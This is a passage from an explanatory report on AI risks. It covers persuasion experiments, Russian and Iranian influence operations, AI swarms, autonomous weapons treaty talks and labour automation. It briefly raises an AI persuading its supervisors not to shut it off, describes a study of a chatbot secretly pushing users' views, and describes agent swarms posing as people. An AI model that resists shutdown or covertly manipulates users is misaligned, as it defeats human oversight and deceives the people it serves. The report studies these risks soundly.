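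## Manipulation, persuasion and false information

People often use "misinformation" for both a chatbot's mistakes, such as telling a patient the wrong dose, and the falsehoods it produces on request, such as an invented scandal about a hospital. A better chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but the scandals it invented would be more convincing. Many people also include the fear that AI will talk the public into things. One of the most common worries on Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel was "disinformation and influence", which combines lying with persuasion. These problems have different causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

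### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line. A chatbot that gives residents the wrong polling date produces a falsehood by accident. A campaign group that uses the chatbot to forge a leaked budget is spreading disinformation, because the group knows the budget is fake. A chatbot that describes how trams affected traffic in other cities is persuading by argument. A companion app that tells a lonely user it will be hurt if she votes for the tram is manipulating her, because the appeal bypasses her judgement and has nothing to do with trams.

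True information can be used to manipulate people. For example, an app could frighten an anxious user by showing her only reports of tram accidents, all of them true. Honest arguments can also be inaccurate, because a sincere speaker can get the figures wrong. The hardest cases to classify involve concealment. If a tram manufacturer secretly pays for a chatbot's arguments, residents can still weigh the arguments, but they can't take the source into account. Many people would call that manipulation even if every argument were sound.

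The remedies differ too. More accurate models would correct the polling date, and investigators might trace the forged budget, but neither remedy would help the user of the companion app.

### What each community fears

Ethics researchers worry mainly about autonomy and democracy. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle points out that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority. On this view, persuasion is harmless, even necessary, as long as people can consider reliable information about many positions. AI becomes a threat when it floods the public with falsehoods or when a few companies decide which arguments people hear.

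Many safety researchers also worry about loss of control. An AI system that could talk its supervisors out of switching it off would not need to break through any technical barrier. Davidson and colleagues listed persuasion, strategy and hacking among the abilities that could help a small group seize power in a country.

Security researchers look for the attacker. From this point of view, it makes sense that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams and political influence operations together, because fraudsters and propagandists both need a false identity and a way to reach their targets.

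Economists focus on the damage to markets. Buyers who can't tell real reviews from fake ones may stop paying extra for good products, and honest sellers then lose their reward for quality. The "informational collapse" described at the Stanford conference is a different problem, since it could happen without any lies if nobody earned enough from producing accurate information.

### How far one conversation can move people

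*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference in average opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

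The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. A conversation had a larger effect than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The team studied what makes a model persuasive. Computing power and personalization mattered less than people had feared. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving it personal information about the participant added only 0.4. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

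The AI's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Instructing the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling it to "be as persuasive as you can". Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The experiments mostly tested persuasion by argument, so they don't show how well AI could exploit loneliness or fear over months.

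Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1-8B, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That may be right, but the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, and a propagandist would need a substitute for both the model and the data.

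In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted only a few rounds but changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements usually do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

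Two studies extend these results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with, among others, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive, but the contest was in writing, which gives an obvious advantage to a machine that can produce facts instantly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinion, but they warn that results about attitudes may be a poor guide to what people will do.

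### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, using an AI model whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect (percentage points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
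|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The team also estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would raise the effect to 15.9 points. The model would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims on average, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

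The evidence suggests that lies don't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Rand's explanation for the false claims is that a speaker who needs a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

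Most of the falsehoods in these conversations were probably accidental, even though the persuasion was deliberate. A rule against intentional disinformation would miss them, because a campaign could sincerely tell its chatbot to use only facts and still mislead thousands of people. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that this imbalance persisted "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

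The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable. The last row of the table shows that training can improve accuracy without reducing persuasion, and among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so today's may make fewer errors for the same number of claims.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden purpose

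In these experiments, people took part in a conversation that researchers had arranged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a chatbot service and had registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

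For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end of the eight weeks.

The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about as much as a typical campaign advertisement moves opinion of a candidate. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a ballot. On that measure, the secret campaign gained one percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation gained 21.

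The subject seldom came up, but that explains only part of the gap. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the secret group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Assignment to the secret campaign raised the share of people who received an argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who received such an argument, which is only a fifth of 0.36.

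The arguments were also short. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends on the quantity of information, since a passing remark can't contain much.

Timing also accounts for some of the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the secret group had last read about UBI days or weeks earlier. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, roughly 40% of the effect survived for a month. If the effect of the UBI conversation faded at that rate, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month, which is four times the effect of the secret campaign rather than ten. This comparison is rough because it spans different countries and topics, but it suggests that the tenfold figure exaggerates the gap.

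People in the secret group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably influence each user more but have fewer users. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it.

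### From experiments to elections

The experiments show that AI can change people's minds in a political conversation, but few people have such conversations with it outside a survey. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. Velez and colleagues also expect that users who bring up the subject themselves mostly follow politics closely, and such people's opinions are usually the hardest to change.

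The effects measured in the laboratory would also be smaller in an election for other reasons. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so nearly everyone's views could shift towards the position it argued for. A company that favoured one candidate would spend much of its effort on voters who already agreed. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris, so if both campaigns had equally good chatbots, much of the effect on the result would cancel out. It would not cancel out if one side controlled the chatbot that most people used, so persuasion is partly a problem of concentrated power.

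Small effects can still decide close elections. Suppose a third of voters use a biased chatbot that raises its favored candidate's share among them by one percentage point. The candidate's share of the whole vote rises by a third of a point, and the margin over a single opponent by two thirds of a point. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on views of a well-known candidate than on views of UBI, which they chose partly because few Americans have firm views on it. But their chatbot was deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained it to persuade. People who use the same assistant for years may also come to trust it more than these participants did after a month.

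The evidence suggests that secretly changing a chatbot's instructions would be a weak way to swing a national election in 2026. It is much less informative about harm to individuals, because a fraudster needs to deceive only a few people completely, which would barely change an average effect across thousands of voters.

### Russian and Iranian operations in 2026

Influence operations give some idea of how propagandists use AI when they have to find their own audience. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They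 hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who wrote much of the published material themselves.

The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mostly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In one, they described sending schools in Lima a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles detest. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. The trick depended on a believable email and an existing grievance rather than on a chatbot's ability to persuade people.

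The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

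OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a 5 for the Russian campaign and a 4 for the Iranian one, the first the company had described as high-impact. The Iranian comments alone received a 2. These ratings match a pattern across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, in which material that gets into real news outlets tends to spread further than posts from fake accounts. AI makes text easy to produce, but an editor's trust and an existing readership are still hard to gain.

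Even the high ratings measure how far an operation spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI warns that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, perhaps to impress their superiors. The company considers AI's role modest, writing that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it can see only what people do with its own products. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in its reports.

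### Swarms of AI agents

That blind spot matters for the most alarming forecast. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of large groups of AI agents that keep up false identities for long periods, join online communities and adapt to the people they meet there. The main danger they describe is a false consensus. If forty agents posing as members of a parents' forum turn against a vaccine over several months, a reader may change her mind without hearing a strong argument, because she wants to agree with people she takes for her neighbours.

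This is manipulation more than persuasion by argument, so neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested it. Schroeder and colleagues also fear that swarms could harass opponents, weaken trust in institutions and plant text for future models to learn from. The Iranian comments failed, which is some evidence against the forecast, but posting batches of disconnected comments is a much cruder technique than using forty characters with histories and friends. The article is a warning about what existing components could do together, and real swarms could be ineffective or too well hidden to count.

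Its 22 authors include Nick Bostrom, one of the founders of the debate about superintelligence, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for language models. They also include Dawn Song, a computer security researcher; Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize; and Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan. Most of the others study psychology, networks or online behaviour, including Rand, who also worked on the persuasion experiments.

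The list therefore joins safety and security researchers with social scientists, and it includes both a believer in superintelligence and a sceptic. It crosses the usual divide between safety and ethics less clearly. Nobody who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" is on it, and few of the names come from the research tradition around the FAccT conference. Researchers in that tradition may still accept the text, because Schroeder and colleagues trace the harms to design, commercial incentives and governance, and prefer practical mechanisms to companies' voluntary promises. They recommend continuous detection, ways to verify where content comes from, and limited use of defensive AI, all of which people can support without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible.

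### Where companies and regulators rank manipulation

The leading developers disagree about whether persuasion is among the most severe risks. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

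OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to revise the framework a few weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the changes it described concern security, monitoring and alignment, not persuasion.

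By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of critical capabilities in September 2025, and the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm is likely to result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes harmful manipulation.

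The two companies differ mainly on when to act against manipulation. Google tests for the ability before release, while OpenAI mainly polices use of its product afterwards. The October bans show that policing can find real campaigns, but the Iranian articles had already been appearing for more than a year. Testing happens earlier, but nobody yet knows which test result would predict severe harm. A model that scored well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments might have almost no effect in Velez and colleagues'. Google DeepMind (2026) has tried to make its tests more informative by measuring both how often a model attempts manipulation and how well the attempts work, and by recording behaviour as well as opinions.

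Google's framework would also miss the case that Velez and colleagues studied, in which the company that runs the chatbot uses it to persuade people. The framework classes manipulation as misuse by "threat actors", and relies on background checks and access restrictions to stop rogue employees. Neither measure would stop the company's leaders from ordering the manipulation themselves. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send chatbots the same questions at intervals and check whether the answers have become more political. The auditors wouldn't need access to the model's parameters, because any argument a chatbot uses to persuade people has to appear in its answers.

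## Autonomous weapons and military AI

Armed forces use AI for jobs as different as steering drones and ordering spare parts. The dangerous uses differ mainly in what the AI does and how much time a person has to stop it. The Delphi study combined several of these uses under "weapons and cyberattacks".

### Kinds of military AI

The United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). A drone sent to destroy guns hidden in a forest is an autonomous weapon if it recognises a gun and fires without human approval. If a pilot watches through the drone's camera and decides when to fire, it doesn't meet the definition, even if software does all the flying.

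News reports often blur this difference. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, counts the drones in Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran among autonomous weapons, although many drones have pilots. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. But activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say this has happened in some instances but not on a large scale.

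Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by themselves. Few people object to these guns, because they target missiles, the sea around the ship is mostly empty, and the crew can switch them off. Weapons that search a wide area for vehicles or people are much more controversial.

Other software only recommends targets. It might analyze aerial photographs and mark 180 probable guns on a map, leaving an officer to approve each strike. The officer legally makes the decision, but an hour to review them all would allow only 20 seconds per target, hardly enough to check the software's work. A treaty limited to weapons that fire without approval would not cover this software.

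In nuclear command, AI could help detect a missile launch, assess it or pass on orders. It could be dangerous even without controlling any weapon, because a president with ten minutes to respond might believe a false warning from it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved more missiles.

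Battlefield rules are of little use against AI that helps someone design a virus or find a flaw in a power company's software, because that help comes before any attack. Safeguards on AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and faster software repairs are more relevant.

### How military AI could cause harm

An accurate autonomous weapon can still hit more wrong targets than right ones. Suppose autonomous drones search a district that contains 10 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles. They recognise 95% of the tanks and mistake one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. On average they will attack 9.5 tanks (10 × 0.95) and 10 civilian vehicles (10,000 × 0.001). A soldier who makes such a mistake may stop after the first car, but a hundred drones with the same software can repeat it within minutes. Tests before the war may not reveal the problem, because the enemy has an incentive to make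 the battlefield look different from the test range.

When opposing forces both use autonomous weapons, an error by one system can start a battle. If a patrol drone mistakes a flare for gunfire and shoots back, the other side's system may respond before an officer on either side knows what happened. Stock exchanges can halt trading when automated programs drive prices down, but nobody has the authority to halt two opposing armies. No known war has started this way, so the argument depends on analogies and on near misses such as the Soviet false missile alarm of 1983.

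When an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, it may also be impossible to hold any individual criminally responsible, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Prosecutors can charge a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian, and perhaps the commander who gave the order. But if an autonomous weapon mistakes a family's car for a tank, the commander did not choose the car, the programmer did not intend its destruction, and no court can punish software. The state remains responsible for what its forces do, though, and a court might still convict a commander who knew that the weapon was unreliable.

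Autonomous weapons could also make mass killing cheap. The number of people an army can kill with rifles is limited by how many soldiers it can recruit, feed and persuade, but with autonomous weapons it would be limited mostly by money. If small armed drones cost $1,000 each and one in ten kills someone, $10 million buys enough drones to kill 1,000 people. Drone parts are also harder for inspectors to track than the uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need, because they are ordinary commercial goods. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) quotes a UN committee resolution that lists proliferation "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" among the dangers.

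Finally, machines would carry out orders that soldiers sometimes refuse, such as firing on a crowd, so they could help someone stage a coup. Engineers could program a weapon to reject illegal orders, but a government that wanted to give such orders could have the program changed. Leaders may also start wars more readily if few of their own soldiers will die.

### Why each community objects

Ethics researchers and human rights groups base their objections to autonomous weapons on the laws of war and on human dignity. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (United Nations, 2023) reports that Egypt's representative said an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill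 or harm people. The argument from dignity is that a person should not die because a sensor matched a pattern, without anyone considering whether to kill them. Better technology could answer many of the legal objections, but the dignity objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

Safety researchers worry about loss of control, because a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend is more dangerous if it commands weapons. They also worry about racing, because an army that fears falling behind may deploy a system before anyone has finished testing it. Max Tegmark, who founded the institute behind the 2023 pause letter, criticised states for merely talking about autonomous weapons "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities", ABC News reports. His complaint concerns present harm, which critics had accused the institute of neglecting. Tegmark and groups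 such as Human Rights Watch both want legally binding rules on autonomous weapons.

Security researchers think about what an enemy could do with autonomous weapons. Someone who finds a flaw in one drone may be able to take over every drone of that model. An opponent could also fool a drone's image recognition with a painted pattern, or capture the drone and copy it. A security researcher might therefore accept autonomous weapons that were hard to hack and hard for criminals to get, while someone who objects on grounds of dignity would still reject them.

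Economists can explain why states might build weapons that they would all prefer not to exist. Suppose two states each decide whether to build them, and score the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | State B refrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| State A refrains | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| State A builds | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and score 2, though each would have scored 3 if neither had built. A treaty could help, but only if each could tell whether the other was cheating. That would be difficult, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for a pilot's approval into one that doesn't.

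The table shows how a race could arise, but its scores are assumptions. Armies have used few autonomous weapons and keep their cost and performance secret, so economists have little data to estimate the real scores. If the weapons proved too unreliable to be worth having, building them would score lower than refraining, and no treaty would be needed to end the race.

### The case for military AI

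Whether an autonomous weapon is too dangerous depends partly on what an army would use instead. Suppose an army wants to destroy 10 tanks in a district with 10,000 civilian vehicles. Drones might hit civilians, but an artillery barrage would too. If engineers reduced the drones' false alarms from one vehicle in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the expected number of civilian vehicles hit would fall from 10 to 0.1. A drone can also circle for a second look without risking a pilot's life, and it does not act out of panic or revenge. If such weapons did spare civilians, refusing to use them would also lead to deaths.

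Defence often requires speed, and a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. If enemy jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, the drone is useless unless it can finish its task alone. Autonomy also helps a country with fewer soldiers than its neighbour. A government that gave up these weapons while a hostile neighbour kept them might make an attack more likely. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which suggests how fragile a ban can be when a member's main opponent has not joined.

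These arguments for autonomous weapons have limits. Precision reduces civilian deaths per strike but may not reduce the total. If each strike kills half as many civilians but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by 50%. The case is also much stronger for weapons that shoot at missiles and tanks than for weapons that target people, because recognising a tank is easier than telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle or a soldier who is trying to surrender. Deterrence is a reason not to disarm alone, but not a reason to reject a treaty that the opponent would also keep.

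### Negotiations at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In October 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and the Secretary-General asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

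Supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A text goes to the Assembly's disarmament committee and then to the full Assembly. The table combines figures from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the coalition's 2025 article and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

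| Subject and date | Stage | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2024 | Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| AI in the military generally, November 2025 | Committee | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, November 2025 | Committee | 115 | 8 | 44 |

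In the full UN General Assembly, 166 states voted for the 2024 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The resolution also opened consultations in New York to every member state.

The majorities were large, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the United States and Russia opposed both the general resolution on military AI and the one on nuclear command. Few states deny that military AI is risky, but the nuclear resolution had 51 fewer supporters than the general one. Some states may have abstained because they rely on their own or an ally's nuclear weapons.

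On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries negotiating under the convention agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

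The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement that a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning. One diplomat who wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

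The United States and Russia, the two largest opponents, gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked negotiators to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Those laws do forbid attacking civilians with any weapon, autonomous or not. The majority answered that the laws of war were written for human decisions. They do not specify, for example, how long a weapon may search for targets by itself or whether someone must be able to call it back.

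All 128 parties to the convention have to agree on a text, which gives opponents a great advantage. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). States don't decide independently, but the calculation illustrates how little opposition can block a treaty that almost all of them want.

Some observers and former military officials therefore told Farge that states should consider negotiating elsewhere. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both times without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could come sooner and be stricter. It might discourage manufacturers and put pressure on countries that stayed out, but it would not bind the armies most likely to deploy the weapons in large numbers.

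### Researchers who would refuse the work

The people who build AI can also refuse to work on military projects. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Among these, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

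The researchers' opinion of military work depended heavily on its purpose. Among them, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for logistics. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the average was −1.3 for weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics.

In the survey, 31% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons. They made up 42% of those who opposed such work, which implies that about 74% of the researchers opposed it at least somewhat (0.31 / 0.42). However, people give up nothing by saying in a survey that they would resign, and they give up much less by signing a petition than by resigning.

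Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers trusted the American military less than the public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States gave the military 0.73 for how likely it was to use advanced AI in the public interest, while the American public gave it 1.56. Researchers also rated the importance of managing the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI lower than the public did, with an average of 1.8 out of 3 compared with 2.5. The question's wording may have lowered the researchers' score, since someone can consider that competition dangerous without believing that companies and governments can manage it.

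The researchers answered in 2019 and the public in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before armies used chatbots. More recent evidence is less detailed. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers how government funding should change and found clear support for more spending on health care and education but "much weaker enthusiasm for military AI". A researcher could give that answer because they think autonomous weapons are immoral or because they think armies already have enough money. In the same survey, only 0.2% of the written answers about respondents' greatest worries were about geopolitics. AI researchers' reluctance to support military work therefore doesn't show that they consider an arms race the greatest danger.

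### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Google could drop Project Maven and keep its advertising business, but Anthropic faced more serious consequences when it tried to limit the military's use of its Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts.

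Two courts reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, because the designations relied on different laws. Neither decision settles whether the military should use AI for the two purposes to which Anthropic objected.

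The government and Anthropic's supporters can both appeal to the fear of concentrated power. The government can argue that elected leaders, not a company's executives, should decide how a country defends itself, and that no army should depend on a supplier that could alter its systems during a war. Anthropic's supporters can reply that if machines replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, the company that makes the machines may be one of the few parties left that can refuse.

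As a technical compromise, Anthropic could give the Pentagon a fixed copy of Claude to run on military computers that the company can't access. Anthropic could then no longer disable or secretly change the model, but it would also have little way to find out whether the military was keeping its promises. Someone else would have to check, such as a court, an inspector or a committee of Congress with access to classified records.

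## Lost jobs and lost bargaining power

Workers on strike and soldiers who refuse an order have power because someone needs their labour. AI that replaced them would take away this power as well as their wages. One claim about AI and work is that it will put people out of work and lower wages. A separate claim is that once companies and governments no longer need human labour, people will lose the influence it gives them, including much of the value of their votes. The first could be true without the second if a country supported millions of unemployed citizens who still controlled their government. Economists can already test the first claim against employment data, but the second is mostly a forecast.

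### How automation changes the demand for labour

Economists often analyse automation with a task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks that people or machines can do. Automation has three effects in this model. The displacement effect is the loss of work when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect is the extra work created when lower costs lead customers to buy more. The new-task effect is the creation of new kinds of work, such as checking the machine's output.

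Suppose a law firm drafts 1,000 contracts a month, each of which takes ten hours. AI then takes over four hours of research per contract, lower prices bring in 300 more contracts, and lawyers spend an hour checking the AI's work on each one:

| Step | Contracts | Human hours per contract | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Displacement effect | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 |
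| Productivity effect | 1,300 | 6 | 7,800 |
| New-task effect | 1,300 | 7 | 9,100 |

The firm ends up needing 9% less labour. If lower prices had brought in 500 more contracts, it would have needed 10,500 hours, 5% more than before. Predicting AI's effect on jobs therefore requires knowing both what AI can do and how much demand will grow.

If AI could do all the tasks, including the checking, human hours per contract would fall to zero, and no increase in demand would create work for people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as AI approaches that point. Wages first rise, because people still do the tasks that limit output, and then fall before automation is complete, because too many people compete for the few tasks that remain. In another version, there are some tasks AI can never do, and wages drop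 sharply but later recover. Healthy wages today are therefore weak evidence against a later collapse.

### Fewer jobs for young Americans

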